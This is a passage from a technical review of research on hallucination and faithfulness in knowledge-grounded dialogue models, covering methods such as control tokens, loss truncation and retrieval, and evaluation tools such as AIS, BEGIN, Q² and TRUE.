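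Training uses the usual loss, with the tokens added to the history and the source as input. The model still learns to imitate the surfing Wizard, but it can learn to limit this to replies that the tokens mark as personal and unsupported.

A live conversation has no gold reply to score, so the researchers always set the tokens to "no first person", "high precision" and "entailed". The model then writes the kind of reply that followed those tokens in training. About 12,000 of the training replies, or 16%, had all three.

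Rashkin and colleagues also tried resampling, in which the model draws up to ten replies and stops at the first that passes all three checks. They tested both methods on two pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5. Three raters then scored 100 replies from each of the T5 versions on a scale of 1 to 5. The results for T5, on topics that also appear in the training data, were:

| Version of T5 | No first person | Lexical precision | Entailed (NLI) | Faithfulness (human) | Objectivity (human) | Relevance (human) |
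|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 51.1% | 64.0% | 45.1% | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Control tokens | 99.7% | 84.3% | 89.0% | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Resampling | 77.5% | 73.3% | 74.7% | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| Both | 99.8% | 85.0% | 94.0% | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The automatic scores use the same measures as the control tokens, so the controlled models would be expected to do well on them. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledged this and relied more on the human ratings, which also improved a lot. However, adding resampling to the control tokens raised the entailment score from 89% to 94%, while human-rated faithfulness fell from 4.64 to 4.42. The drop is small, but it suggests that choosing replies with a classifier can improve the classifier's score without making the replies more faithful.

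Even without controls, T5's and GPT-2's replies had higher entailment rates than the human replies they were trained on. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 audit, in which human judges found more hallucination in GPT-2's replies than in the gold replies.

One printed example illustrates the tokens' effects. A Seeker says that growing up as a redhead was tough but that things are getting better. The source gives the share of people with naturally red hair as 1–2%. Without tokens, T5 generated a reply about loving red hair, which is "so common in 1-2% of the human population". With only the high-precision token, the reply included a false claim to have red hair. This lowered precision only slightly, because the rest of the reply came from the source. With all three tokens, the reply repeated the source almost word for word, which made it faithful but an odd response to someone who had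 just mentioned a hard childhood.

The slightly lower relevance score fits this example, and 42% of a control-token model's replies on Wizard of Wikipedia were later judged uncooperative in the audit. The tokens also did not guarantee a correct answer. One Seeker asked whether George Foreman invented the grill that carries his name. The source credited Michael Boehm, but GPT-2 with control tokens answered, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois".

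### Deleting the unfaithful replies

A simpler method would be to train only on the replies that pass all three checks. Rashkin and colleagues argued against this because it would discard so much data, but they tried it in an appendix. On the same test, T5 trained on only the 12,000 passing replies had an entailment score of 91.9% and a lexical precision of 85.6%, both slightly better than with control tokens alone. On this evidence, the other 84% of the replies added little, though they did not collect human ratings for this model. They argued that control tokens are more flexible, since a developer can change them to get a chattier model.

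Researchers were already filtering ordinary chat data. *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness* (2020) removed unacceptable utterance-response pairs before training, and argued that the loss was acceptable because so much data was available. But grounded conversations are much scarcer, and each has several connected turns.

The second difference led Dziri and colleagues to object, in the FaithDial paper, that filtering may break a conversation's cohesion or force researchers to exclude the whole conversation. In the surfing conversation, the Wizard's reply ends by asking about sharks, and the Seeker's next message begins, "I have no idea how many sharks are in the Gulf of Mexico". Deleting the Wizard's reply would remove the question that the Seeker is answering.

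Keeping only the conversations in which every Wizard reply is faithful would avoid this, but very few would be left. If each reply independently had a 23% chance of being entailed, only $0.23^4$, or about 0.3%, of conversations with four Wizard replies would pass. The true figure is probably higher, because some workers were more careful than others, but still small.

The objection is weaker against a filter that keeps the bad reply in the history but doesn't use it as a training target, because later turns still make sense. However, even this kind of filter can't add faithful answers. If nobody in the data gave a faithful answer to "Do you surf?", the filtered data won't contain one either.

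### Loss truncation

Filtering also requires a way to recognise a bad reply. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) proposed using the model's own loss for this. They tested the idea mainly on writing news headlines, with a smaller test on restaurant descriptions, and did not study dialogue.

They started from a weakness of the usual loss, $-\log p$. The loss on an example is 0.7 if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 6.9 if the probability is 0.001, and it has no upper limit. A model therefore incurs a large loss if it gives a near-zero probability to any human-written example, even a bad one. One headline in their data says that Microsoft made an upgrade available on Thursday, but the model's input text does not mention the day. A model that gives this headline a high probability must also give some probability to adding days to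 other headlines, where they will often be wrong.

Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% required facts missing from the text. These had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% required new facts. High loss therefore looked like a usable sign of hallucination, and they built a training procedure around it:

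1. Train on all the data with the ordinary loss. Losses mean little at the start of training, and even a headline with an invented fact can teach the model to write fluently.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff that separates the highest-loss fraction $c$ from the others. Update the cutoff regularly.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above the cutoff, so that the model learns nothing from it.

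Crowdworkers then rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The new system averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for a model trained with the ordinary loss that used beam search, a standard method for finding a high-probability output. It makes sense that the system beat the human writers, since they had added so many facts of their own. The system also wrote many candidate headlines and picked one from the most probable tenth. Kang and Hashimoto did not report factual ratings for loss truncation without this step, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from truncation.

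### When most examples are noisy

Loss truncation relies on noisy examples having a higher loss than clean ones. An example's loss is higher when the model gives it a lower probability. Truncation begins after the model has already trained on all the data, so an invented fact will have a high loss if invention is rare in that data. But Dziri and colleagues later found unsupported content in 62% of a sample of replies from Wizard of Wikipedia.

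A rough calculation can treat the model as first deciding whether to write a reply with unsupported content, with probabilities that match the training data. With the headlines, the loss is $-\ln 0.35 = 1.05$ for adding unsupported facts and $-\ln 0.65 = 0.43$ for keeping to the text. With Wizard of Wikipedia, the loss is $-\ln 0.62 = 0.48$ for including unsupported content and $-\ln 0.38 = 0.97$ for avoiding it, so the faithful choice now has the higher loss.

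The loss also depends on the remaining words of the reply. A faithful reply can reuse words from the snippet, which makes them easier to predict, so the loss probably still partly reflects faithfulness. But it also penalises a careful paraphrase more than a copied sentence. If the loss is summed over the words, as in the training formula, a long, accurate explanation can easily have a higher loss than a short "I love it too!"

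The theory behind the method also assumes that bad examples are a minority. Kang and Hashimoto wanted a model whose outputs are hard to tell apart from human ones. They measured this with the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. This goal is robust to a small fraction of noise. If most human replies contain hallucinations, though, a model that is hard to tell apart from humans will hallucinate most of the time as well. Their guarantee for truncated training is

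$$\text{distance}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL} + 2c + c^2,$$

where KL measures how badly the model fits the examples that remain. Even with a perfect fit, the right-hand side passes 1 when $c$ is about 0.41, and from then on the guarantee rules nothing out. Removing all the unsupported replies from Wizard of Wikipedia would take a $c$ of at least 0.62.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the assumption that loss separates noisy examples from clean ones on five datasets of summaries and simplified text. They counted an example as noisy if it contained a name, date, number or similar item that was missing from the source. After one pass through the data, noisy examples had a higher average loss, but the two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. On the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had studied, the average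 loss was 0.049 for noisy examples and 0.043 for clean ones. Loss truncation reduced the share of outputs with unsupported items only from 76.9% to 72.6%.

It did better on summaries of medical reviews, where the share fell from 69.3% to 42.7%. Some human summaries in that dataset included the stock phrase "The evidence is current to", followed by a date the source did not give. Models learned the phrase and filled in wrong dates. Most words in a stock phrase are easy to predict, so a summary can contain an invented date without a high overall loss.

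Flores and Cohan therefore computed the cutoff from the names, dates and numbers alone. This lowered the share on the medical summaries to 20.6% but did worse than ordinary truncation on the BBC data. It would not help much with dialogue, because a response like "I absolutely love to surf" contains no name, date or number. In a later comparison by the FaithDial team, however, ordinary truncation reduced human-judged hallucination from 55.8% to 42.5% for T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia.

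### Retrieval augmentation and Knowledge F1

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), Shuster, Poff and colleagues at Facebook treated hallucination mainly as a lack of knowledge. A model that relies on what it stored in training tends to mix up facts. In a chat about the French footballer Thierry Henry, the model BART said that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. Shuster and colleagues gave BART a search system that covered all of Wikipedia.

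The system stores each of 21 million Wikipedia passages as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It turns the conversation into a vector as well and retrieves the passages with the highest dot products, usually five. BART then reads the conversation together with each passage $z$. In one version, called RAG-Token, the probability of the next word is a weighted average over the passages:

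$$p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, \mathcal{H}) = \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid \mathcal{H})\; p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, \mathcal{H}, z).$$

The weight $p_\eta(z \mid \mathcal{H})$ depends on how well the passage matches the conversation. Training still uses the human replies as targets and adjusts both BART and the encoder that turns conversations into vectors, so the search system learns to find passages that make the human reply more probable. In another version, FiD-RAG, BART can use all the passages at once as it generates a reply.

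To measure how well the models used knowledge, Shuster and colleagues introduced Knowledge F1. Ordinary F1 compares the words of a model's reply with those of the human reply. Knowledge F1 compares them with the text that the human had used as a source. If the reply has $|S|$ words, the source has $|k|$ words and they share $m$, the score is

$$\text{Knowledge F1} = \frac{2m}{|S| + |k|},$$

usually multiplied by 100. Like coverage, it ignores meaning. Against the 36-word surfing snippet, the backwards reply "The wave rides on the surfer" scores 29, and the accurate "Waves usually push surfers towards land" scores 10.

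Researchers from the same laboratory judged 100 replies per model on topics outside the training data. They found hallucinations in 68.2% of replies from BART without retrieval and in 7.9% to 21.5% of those from the retrieval models. FiD-RAG had the lowest rate, 7.9%, when given five passages, but its rate rose to 19.8% with 25. Across the nine models, Knowledge F1 correlated at −0.95 with the hallucination rate, though much of this probably comes from BART without retrieval, which was an outlier.

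This was a large improvement, but the raters were asked whether any of the reply was "factually incorrect", not whether the source supported it. Retrieval had corrected the facts, though the replies still expressed personal tastes. In the chat about Henry, FiD-RAG began with "I love him too!" and then correctly gave his birth year as 1977. It also called him the current manager of Monaco, which was out of date but had been true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made. In a chat about Elvis Presley, the human Wizard had written that a grandfather heard Elvis sing live in Memphis. FiD-RAG replied that it really likes "Heartbreak Hotel" and added the correct year of release.

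### What retrieval cannot fix

Retrieval changes the model's input, but the training loss still rewards matching the human reply. If the human replies don't draw on the retrieved text, training does little to teach the model to use it.

Perplexity results from Shuster and colleagues indicate how much the human replies depended on their sources. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word or word piece, measures how hard the human replies are for a model to predict, so it should fall sharply when the model receives a text that the human relied on.

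| What BART received | Wizard of Wikipedia: perplexity | Knowledge F1 | CMU-DoG: perplexity | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 14.8 | 17.7 | 16.3 | 6.6 |
| Conversation and retrieved passages | 11.6 | 26.0 | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| Conversation and the human's recorded source | 7.9 | 61.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| (Human replies, for comparison) | – | 35.9 | – | 5.2 |

Giving the model the sentence the Wizard had clicked nearly halved its perplexity on Wizard of Wikipedia. On CMU-DoG, giving it the recorded section of the film document lowered perplexity by only 9%, so the section did little to help it predict what the worker would write. The retrieved passages helped more than the recorded section, perhaps because workers often used a different section from the one on record.

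The low Knowledge F1 scores on CMU-DoG are weaker evidence because a 13-word reply can't score above about 11 against a 215-word source, even if every word matches.

A model can still learn to hallucinate even when the source helps to predict the replies. The Wizard in the surfing conversation had the right snippet and used its wording, but also added a false claim that a model could learn from. In the 2022 audit, GPT-2 hallucinated in 81% of its replies even though it received the correct snippet for each Wizard of Wikipedia conversation.

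After the audit, some researchers continued to modify the model. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment*, trained GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU-DoG, and attributed its errors to flaws in the knowledge it had stored before this training. They extended some of its layers and trained the new parts to predict names, dates and other factual items. They also used reinforcement learning, which, unlike training it to imitate example replies, rewards the model directly for agreeing with the source. The model wrote a reply, a classifier scored it on whether the source supported it, and training made high-scoring replies more likely.

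In a human evaluation of 100 replies per dataset, the share rated factually correct rose from 65% to 74% on Wizard of Wikipedia and from 69% to 76% on CMU-DoG. The gains may have been modest partly because the training also included a term to keep the model close to its earlier version, which had learned from the original human replies.

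## Human labels and automatic scores for faithfulness, 2021 to 2022

The experiments of 2020 and 2021 are hard to compare because each team asked its raters a different question. The teams also relied on automatic scores that few people had checked against human judgements of individual replies. Two projects that began in 2021 gave annotators a standard question, and one of them used the answers to test the automatic scores.

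### Judging the reply before seeing the source

Rashkin and colleagues turned their "According to $P$, $s$" test into a procedure for annotators, which they call Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). It has two stages:

1. The annotator reads the conversation and the reply, without the source, and decides whether all of the reply's information is interpretable. If it isn't, the task ends there.
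2. The source appears on the screen, and the annotator decides whether it fully supports all of the information in the reply. The instructions suggest putting "according to the document" in front of the reply and asking whether the result is accurate.

The first stage hides the source from annotators because people are used to working out what a speaker means. An annotator who can see a paragraph about George Harrison will readily assume that an unclear "he" refers to him. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial for getting strict answers.

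The second stage is strict as well. In one example from the instructions, the source gives 1904 as the year New York's subway opened, and the reply gives "late 1904". The reply fails, although the subway did open that October. One unsupported detail fails the whole reply, so AIS doesn't separate partial hallucinations from complete ones. A reply doesn't have to be relevant to pass. When a user asked what era the British Invasion happened in, T5 listed the bands at its forefront, and the annotators passed the reply because the document listed the same bands.

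Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad judged the replies. Five of them judged each reply, and the majority determined the final judgment. During the pilot, they had to justify every answer in writing, and a conversational item took them over six minutes on average. By the end, they no longer wrote justifications and needed 73 seconds per item.

For Wizard of Wikipedia, Rashkin and colleagues took 200 replies from each of four models and 200 from the human Wizards. They used only turns where the Seeker's last message contained a question mark, to avoid small talk.

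| Who wrote the replies | Interpretable | Attributable, among the interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues' generative model | 84.4% | 19.8% |
| T5 | 98.4% | 39.8% |
| dodecaDialogue, a model trained on many dialogue tasks | 100% | 60.1% |
| T5 with control tokens and resampling | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| Human Wizards | 100% | 15.6% |

Human judges rated the human Wizards' replies the least faithful. This agrees with the earlier NLI scores, which had suggested that T5 is more faithful than the replies it was trained on. The choice of turns may have widened the gap, since many people will talk about themselves when asked a question like "Do you surf?"

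The low figure for the Wizards doesn't come from unusually harsh annotators. The same team judged 87.8% of the human answers in QReCC, a conversational question-answering dataset, to be attributable. It also gave low marks where it should have, judging only 22% to 25% of T5's interpretable answers attributable when the model had to answer QReCC questions without seeing the document.

To measure agreement, Rashkin and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

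$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is how much the annotators disagreed and $D_e$ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the attribution question for Wizard of Wikipedia, 88% of pairs of answers agreed and alpha was 0.79. On the interpretability question, 93% agreed but alpha was only 0.60. Almost every reply was interpretable, so two people who said yes without reading would also have agreed most of the time.

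Annotators can agree with each other and still be too lenient. Two of the paper's authors judged 50 QReCC answers and agreed on a verdict for each. Alpha between the annotators' answers and these verdicts was only 0.54 for attribution. Many of the disagreements were about names. For example, one answer said "john mayer" created a charity, but the document's sentence about its creation named only "mayer". The annotators accepted this answer, but the authors rejected it. Nobody ran the same comparison on Wizard of Wikipedia.

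### BEGIN's three labels

Researchers who grade systems with AIS need new annotators for each one. An automatic metric would be much cheaper, but testing one requires a large set of model replies that people have already labelled. *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a set, the Benchmark for Evaluation of Grounded Interaction (BEGIN).

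Their first version had 8,113 replies from GPT-2 and T5 and five labels: entailment, contradiction, hallucination, off-topic and generic. Annotators answered a chain of questions about each sentence, mostly on scales of 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the numbers into labels. Agreement between annotators was fairly low, with alpha averaging about 0.41, partly because a disagreement on an early question carried over to the later ones. The labels also overlapped. In the development set, 78% of the "generic" replies may have contained hallucinated information too.

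The final version, under the title *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, replaced the chain with one question: "Which of these best describes the highlighted utterance?" Annotators saw the source, the previous turn and the reply, and had three options:

- **Generic.** The reply is so vague or bland that it tells the reader nothing new.
- **Contains any unsupported information.** The document can't fully verify what the reply shares. This covers false claims, unverifiable claims, and personal stories and opinions.
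- **All information is fully supported by the document.**

Alpha rose to 0.7. The simpler question is the likely reason, though the replies had changed as well.

The final set has 12,288 replies. They come from four models (GPT-2, T5, T5 with control tokens, and DoHA, a version of BART with an added attention mechanism for the document), which Dziri and colleagues trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat. The models generated each word by sampling from the most likely candidates that together made up 90% of the probability. Annotators found 23.5% of the replies fully attributable, 6.4% generic and 70.1% unattributable. The last figure depends on the sampling method and the mix of models, so it isn't a general rate for grounded dialogue systems.

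### Four ways to score a reply automatically

Many language generation metrics compare a model's output with a human-written answer. Dziri and colleagues instead compared each reply with its source, since the human answer may itself be unfaithful. They tested four families of metrics.

The simplest automatic scores measure word overlap. BLEU and F1 count words that the reply shares with the source. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. None of the three counts synonyms as matches.

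BERTScore tries to fix this. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the sentence around it, so "push" and "carries" can end up close together. Each word of the reply is then matched with the most similar word of the source. In the precision version, with $s_i$ for the vectors of the reply's words and $k_j$ for those of the source, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(s_i, k_j).$$

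A paraphrase can now score well, but the formula still matches words one at a time and doesn't check who did what to whom. Two related metrics are BLEURT, which learns to predict human ratings, and BARTScore, which uses the probability that BART assigns to a text.

The third family of metrics uses questions. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) designed *Q²* for grounded dialogue. In one of their examples, the source describes coffee as "slightly acidic" and as having a stimulating effect on humans. A model replies, "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans."

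1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply. One of them is "coffee".
2. A question generator writes a question that the marked phrase answers, using the reply: "What is very acidic?"
3. A question-answering model answers the question from the reply. If it doesn't return exactly "coffee", Q² throws the question away. Q² also discards questions with "I" or "you" as the subject, or with "my" or "your" in them.
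4. The same model answers the question from the source. It finds no answer, because the source doesn't describe anything as very acidic, so this question scores 0.
5. If the source does give an answer, Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1. Otherwise an NLI model compares them, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction. If it finds neither, the score is the word overlap between the answers.
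6. The reply's score is the average over its questions.

Suppose the second sentence leads to the question "What does it have on humans?" The answers are "stimulating effects" and "a stimulating effect", which should score 1. The whole reply then gets 0.5. Under AIS it would fail, since one detail is wrong. A longer reply with one error among many correct details could average close to 1.

Q² can catch errors in replies that score well on word overlap. A source described the giant panda as "a conservation reliant vulnerable species", and a model replied that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species!" Q² generated the question "What are they reliant on?", found the answer "conservation" in the source, and scored the question 0 because the reply gave a different answer. Q² can also wrongly penalize small talk. A reply that called purple "my favorite color" and correctly placed it between red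 and blue lost points on the question "What is purple?"

NLI classifiers, the fourth family, decide in one step whether the source entails the reply. Most existing training data for this came from other kinds of text, so Dziri and colleagues made their own set, BEGIN-Adversarial, with about 8,000 examples:

- For attributable replies, they took human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia with no first-person pronouns and at least 25% of their words in the source.
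- For unattributable replies, they altered a source by swapping subject and object, or by changing verbs or names, and had GPT-2 reply to the altered version. They also negated human replies, replaced adjectives with their opposites, and borrowed replies from other conversations on the same topic.
- For generic replies, they ran GPT-2 at a low temperature, a setting that makes it stick to its likeliest words.

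The first rule is quite loose. A Wizard's sentence that mentions surfing's Olympic debut would count as attributable if it shared a quarter of its words with the snippet, even if the snippet didn't mention the debut. A classifier trained on this set therefore probably learns to accept some unsupported facts.

### How the scores did on BEGIN

Dziri and colleagues scored the classifiers by macro-averaged F1. For each label, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that label that were correct, and recall is the share of replies with that label that the classifier identified. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and the final score is the unweighted average of the three labels' F1 scores. Generic replies therefore count for a third of the score, though they make up 6.4% of the data.

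| Training data | F1, T5 classifier | F1, RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (general NLI, 433,000 pairs) | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| DNLI (dialogue and personal profiles, 343,000 pairs) | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| AugWoW (fact-checking in dialogue) | 37.8 | 29.7 |
| BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| MNLI, then BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.3 | 45.2 |

No classifier scored above 46, while individual human labels had a precision of 96.4% against the majority vote. The two measures aren't quite the same, and each person's label presumably counted toward the majority, but the gap is far too large for these details to explain.

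The scores in the first three rows make the NLI classifiers look worse than they are, because NLI labels don't correspond exactly to BEGIN's. Dziri and colleagues treated "entails" as attributable, "contradicts" as unattributable and "neither" as generic. Under this mapping, "I absolutely love to surf" counts as generic, although it isn't. In the development set of BEGIN's first version, only 0.6% of replies contradicted their source.

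An NLI classifier that never made a mistake would find all the attributable replies, for an F1 of 1. If contradictions are 0.6% of the final data as well, it would label as "generic" both the 6.4% of replies that are generic and the other 69.5% that are unattributable. Its F1 would be 0.16 for "generic" and 0.02 for "unattributable", so the average would be $(1 + 0.16 + 0.02)/3 = 0.39$. Even if contradictions were ten times as common, the average would be only 0.44. The MNLI classifiers were therefore not far below the best score they could have reached. This limit doesn't apply to the classifiers trained on BEGIN-Adversarial, which learned the three labels directly and still scored at most 45.9.

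The other metrics produce scores rather than labels, so Dziri and colleagues examined how the scores were distributed. Attributable replies had the highest median on every metric, as they should. But the scores of generic and unattributable replies overlapped heavily, and generic replies had the lower median on the overlap and similarity metrics. A developer who used such a score to choose between replies would often pick a misleading claim over a harmless "That's nice". Q² scores didn't separate the two groups either.

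### Copied words and long sources

Dziri and colleagues then sorted the replies by density, which measures how long the copied fragments are. On every metric they tried, unsupported replies that copied a lot from the source scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased it. This is the same problem as in the backwards surfer example, now found across thousands of real model outputs. The classifiers had the same weakness. They recognised support much better in copied replies, but were usually worse at spotting unsupported content in those replies.

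Q² was a partial exception because, unlike the other metrics, it scored supported paraphrased replies clearly higher than unsupported ones. But it scored copied replies higher still, whether or not they were supported.

Checkers newer than the 2022 metrics still show this bias. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five of them, including GPT-4 Turbo, on summaries, search-based answers and other text, but not on knowledge-grounded dialogue. When unsupported claims in summaries and long answers shared many word pairs with the source, the checkers caught only about half of them. The checkers were also more likely to reject supported claims that were heavily paraphrased.

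The metrics also did worse on longer sources. In BEGIN, the source averages 27 words for Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 for CMU-DoG and 271 for Topical-Chat. All the metrics gave higher scores to Wizard of Wikipedia replies, whatever their label. Attributable replies from the other two datasets got nearly the same scores as unattributable ones. For the RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI, F1 on attributable replies was 10 points lower on Topical-Chat than on Wizard of Wikipedia.

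This is partly arithmetic for word-overlap F1, because the source's length is in the denominator. For the other scores, a longer source gives more chances to miss the one relevant sentence. But three datasets can't isolate the effect of length, since they also differ in subject matter and in how people used the text.

Some checkers can read only a few hundred words at once, so they split the source into chunks and accept a claim if any one chunk supports it. A claim that combines facts from two chunks is then supported by neither. When Godbole and Jia made a checker that can read longer texts work in 500-word chunks, it rejected more claims, especially those whose words were spread over several chunks.

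### Why a high correlation can mislead

Researchers often defend a metric by showing that it correlates with human ratings, and Honovich and colleagues had a strong result of this kind. They took 244 conversations for which they had both a consistent and an inconsistent reply. From these they built five simulated systems, in which 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the replies were inconsistent. They then checked whether each metric's average score ranked the five in the right order, and repeated the process 1,000 times. They also tested some of the metrics on single replies, counting a reply as consistent if it scored above 0.5.

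| Metric | Rank correlation over five systems | Accuracy on single replies |
|---|---|---|
| Q² | 0.98 | 77.3% |
| NLI on the whole reply | 0.92 | 65.3% |
| Word overlap with the source | 0.88 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.85 | – |

The NLI model has a correlation of 0.92 and is wrong about a third of the replies. The two numbers are compatible because averaging hides errors. If supported replies score $\mu_s$ on average and unsupported ones $\mu_u$, a system in which a share $c$ of the replies is unsupported should average

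$$\mu_s - c\,(\mu_s - \mu_u).$$

This falls as $c$ rises whenever $\mu_s$ is larger than $\mu_u$, however much the individual scores overlap. For dodecaDialogue's replies, the average word overlap was 0.43 for consistent replies and 0.30 for inconsistent ones. That gap is of little use for judging one reply, but averaging over the 350 replies in each imaginary system cancels much of the noise. Small ranking errors also have little effect on the correlation. With five systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it only from 1 to 0.9.

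A metric's errors cancel out only if they are unrelated to which system wrote the reply. The imaginary systems all drew on the same pool, so they copied from their sources to about the same extent. Real systems differ in how much they copy. A model with control tokens for high precision copies a great deal, so a metric that gives copied text higher scores will favour that model however many replies are scored. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) reported this sort of failure in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. They found signs that metrics for summaries and dialogue that don't use a human-written answer may rely on word overlap, length and how predictable the text is. These metrics made many errors when ranking the best abstractive summarisers of the time.

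Correlation computed over individual replies can also mislead. In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, 45 are supported copies, 45 are unsupported and use their own words, 5 are supported paraphrases and 5 are unsupported copies. A metric that only detects copying would be right about 90 of them, and its correlation with the human labels would be 0.8, but it would be wrong about every supported paraphrase and unsupported copy. The overall correlation does not reveal this failure unless researchers examine such replies separately, as Dziri and colleagues did using density.

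### The more favourable results

Two of the methods did much better in a larger comparison published in the same year as BEGIN's final version. *TRUE* (Honovich and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrase, and converted all their labels to consistent or inconsistent. It evaluated each metric by ROC AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen consistent text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, and is 50% for guessing.

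An NLI model built on the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, averaged 81.5, and a version of Q² rebuilt with the same T5 averaged 80.7. BERTScore averaged 71.4 and word-overlap F1 63.8. Averaging the scores of Q² and two NLI methods gave 86.0, so the methods made somewhat different mistakes. On the three dialogue datasets, the results were:

| Dataset | Q² | NLI | BERTScore | Word-overlap F1 |
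|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, early version (836 examples) | 79.7 | 82.6 | 87.9 | 86.4 |
| Honovich and colleagues' replies (1,088) | 80.9 | 72.7 | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| DialFact, claims in conversation (8,689) | 86.1 | 77.7 | 64.2 | 72.3 |

The first row shows the pattern from the example of 100 imaginary replies in real data. In the early BEGIN data, supported text had an average word-overlap F1 of 0.55 with its source, and unsupported text 0.21. Supported text tended to copy more from its source, so the crudest metrics ranked highest. In the second dataset, the averages were 0.37 and 0.26, and the same metrics did much worse.

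Q² and NLI score well here and poorly in BEGIN's own test mainly because *TRUE* only requires a metric to separate consistent text from everything else. Its version of BEGIN counts generic replies as inconsistent, so a metric isn't penalized for confusing them with hallucinations. NLI's "neither" label also counts as inconsistent here, which is correct, whereas in Dziri and colleagues' three-way test it led to "I absolutely love to surf" being classified as a generic reply.

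The labels differ too. Honovich and colleagues hold that consistency doesn't apply to opinions and small talk, so Q² discards questions about "I" and "my". BEGIN's annotators had to mark the same content as unsupported. The surfing Wizard could therefore pass Q² but be marked unsupported under BEGIN's rules, with no mistake by the metric or the annotators. *TRUE* isn't entirely consistent about this, since the early BEGIN labels it reuses also treat opinions as hallucinations.

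Honovich and colleagues also chose which replies to label. Three of them read the output of two models until they had 150 consistent and 150 inconsistent replies from each, skipping consistent ones that were only small talk. Q² failed to produce a usable question for 6–8% of these replies. On a random sample it failed for about 20% and used plain NLI instead. Its 77.3% accuracy may therefore overstate how well it works on ordinary conversation, though the team deliberately picked inconsistent replies that sounded clear and coherent.

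ROC AUC uses only the order of the scores within one dataset, so a metric can do well even if no one knows which threshold separates supported text from unsupported text. A developer needs that threshold to filter replies. BEGIN's results on long sources suggest that a threshold set on Wizard of Wikipedia would reject many good replies from Topical-Chat. The dialogue sources in *TRUE* average 23 to 26 words, so its dialogue results don't test this. Its summaries have longer sources, and the best metrics got worse on those beyond 200 words, but the NLI model and Q² still scored above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 words.

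Some of the metrics' apparent errors were errors in the human labels. *TRUE* re-examined 80 examples that the three best metrics all got wrong, and judged the label to be wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample, it found 10 wrong labels in 100. Personal remarks were also a common problem. In the paper's error analysis, 10 of the 62 dialogue replies combined a remark such as "I've never heard of stamps" with a correct fact from the source.

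Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, later removed one of the differences by testing metrics on BEGIN's final data without the generic replies. This leaves only two labels, and 82% of the remaining Topical-Chat replies are hallucinated. For each numeric metric, they chose the threshold that produced the best F1, weighted by how common each label is. With its best threshold, BERTScore marked 3,804 of 3,805 Topical-Chat replies as hallucinated. Its F1 is 0.90 on the hallucinated replies and 0 on the others, or $0.82 \times 0.90 = 0.74$ overall, which looks respectable even though the metric barely distinguished between the two kinds of reply.

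Marking every reply as hallucinated scores 0.47 on the Wizard of Wikipedia replies, of which only 61% are hallucinated. On the same replies, a critic trained on FaithDial scored 0.83, a judge built on GPT-4o mini scored 0.77, and Q² scored 0.45. Q² also did worse than marking everything as hallucinated on the other two datasets. These results are surprising because the threshold was chosen to maximise the same score, so they may reflect how Kulkarni and colleagues set up the test more than Q² itself.

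## The 2022 audit of datasets and models

Dziri and colleagues wanted to know whether hallucination came from the datasets or the models. They knew of no earlier audit of the conversations themselves, since most researchers had tried to fix hallucination by improving the model. They had no reliable automatic score, so they had people read and label the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, along with the replies of three models trained on each dataset. They then compared the hallucination rates.

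### Five labels and six speech acts

Each reply got one of five labels. "Entailment" marks a faithful reply that also fits the conversation, and "hallucination" on its own means that the source supports none of the reply. These examples are all human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Entailment | Asked where dragons come from, the Wizard isn't sure but says they feature in the myths of many cultures, as the snippet does |
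| Hallucination | The snippet is about time-travel stories in general, and the Wizard names a favourite Harry Potter film |
| Partial hallucination | The Wizard agrees with the Seeker that romance is portrayed as something unattainable, then restates the snippet's definition of love |
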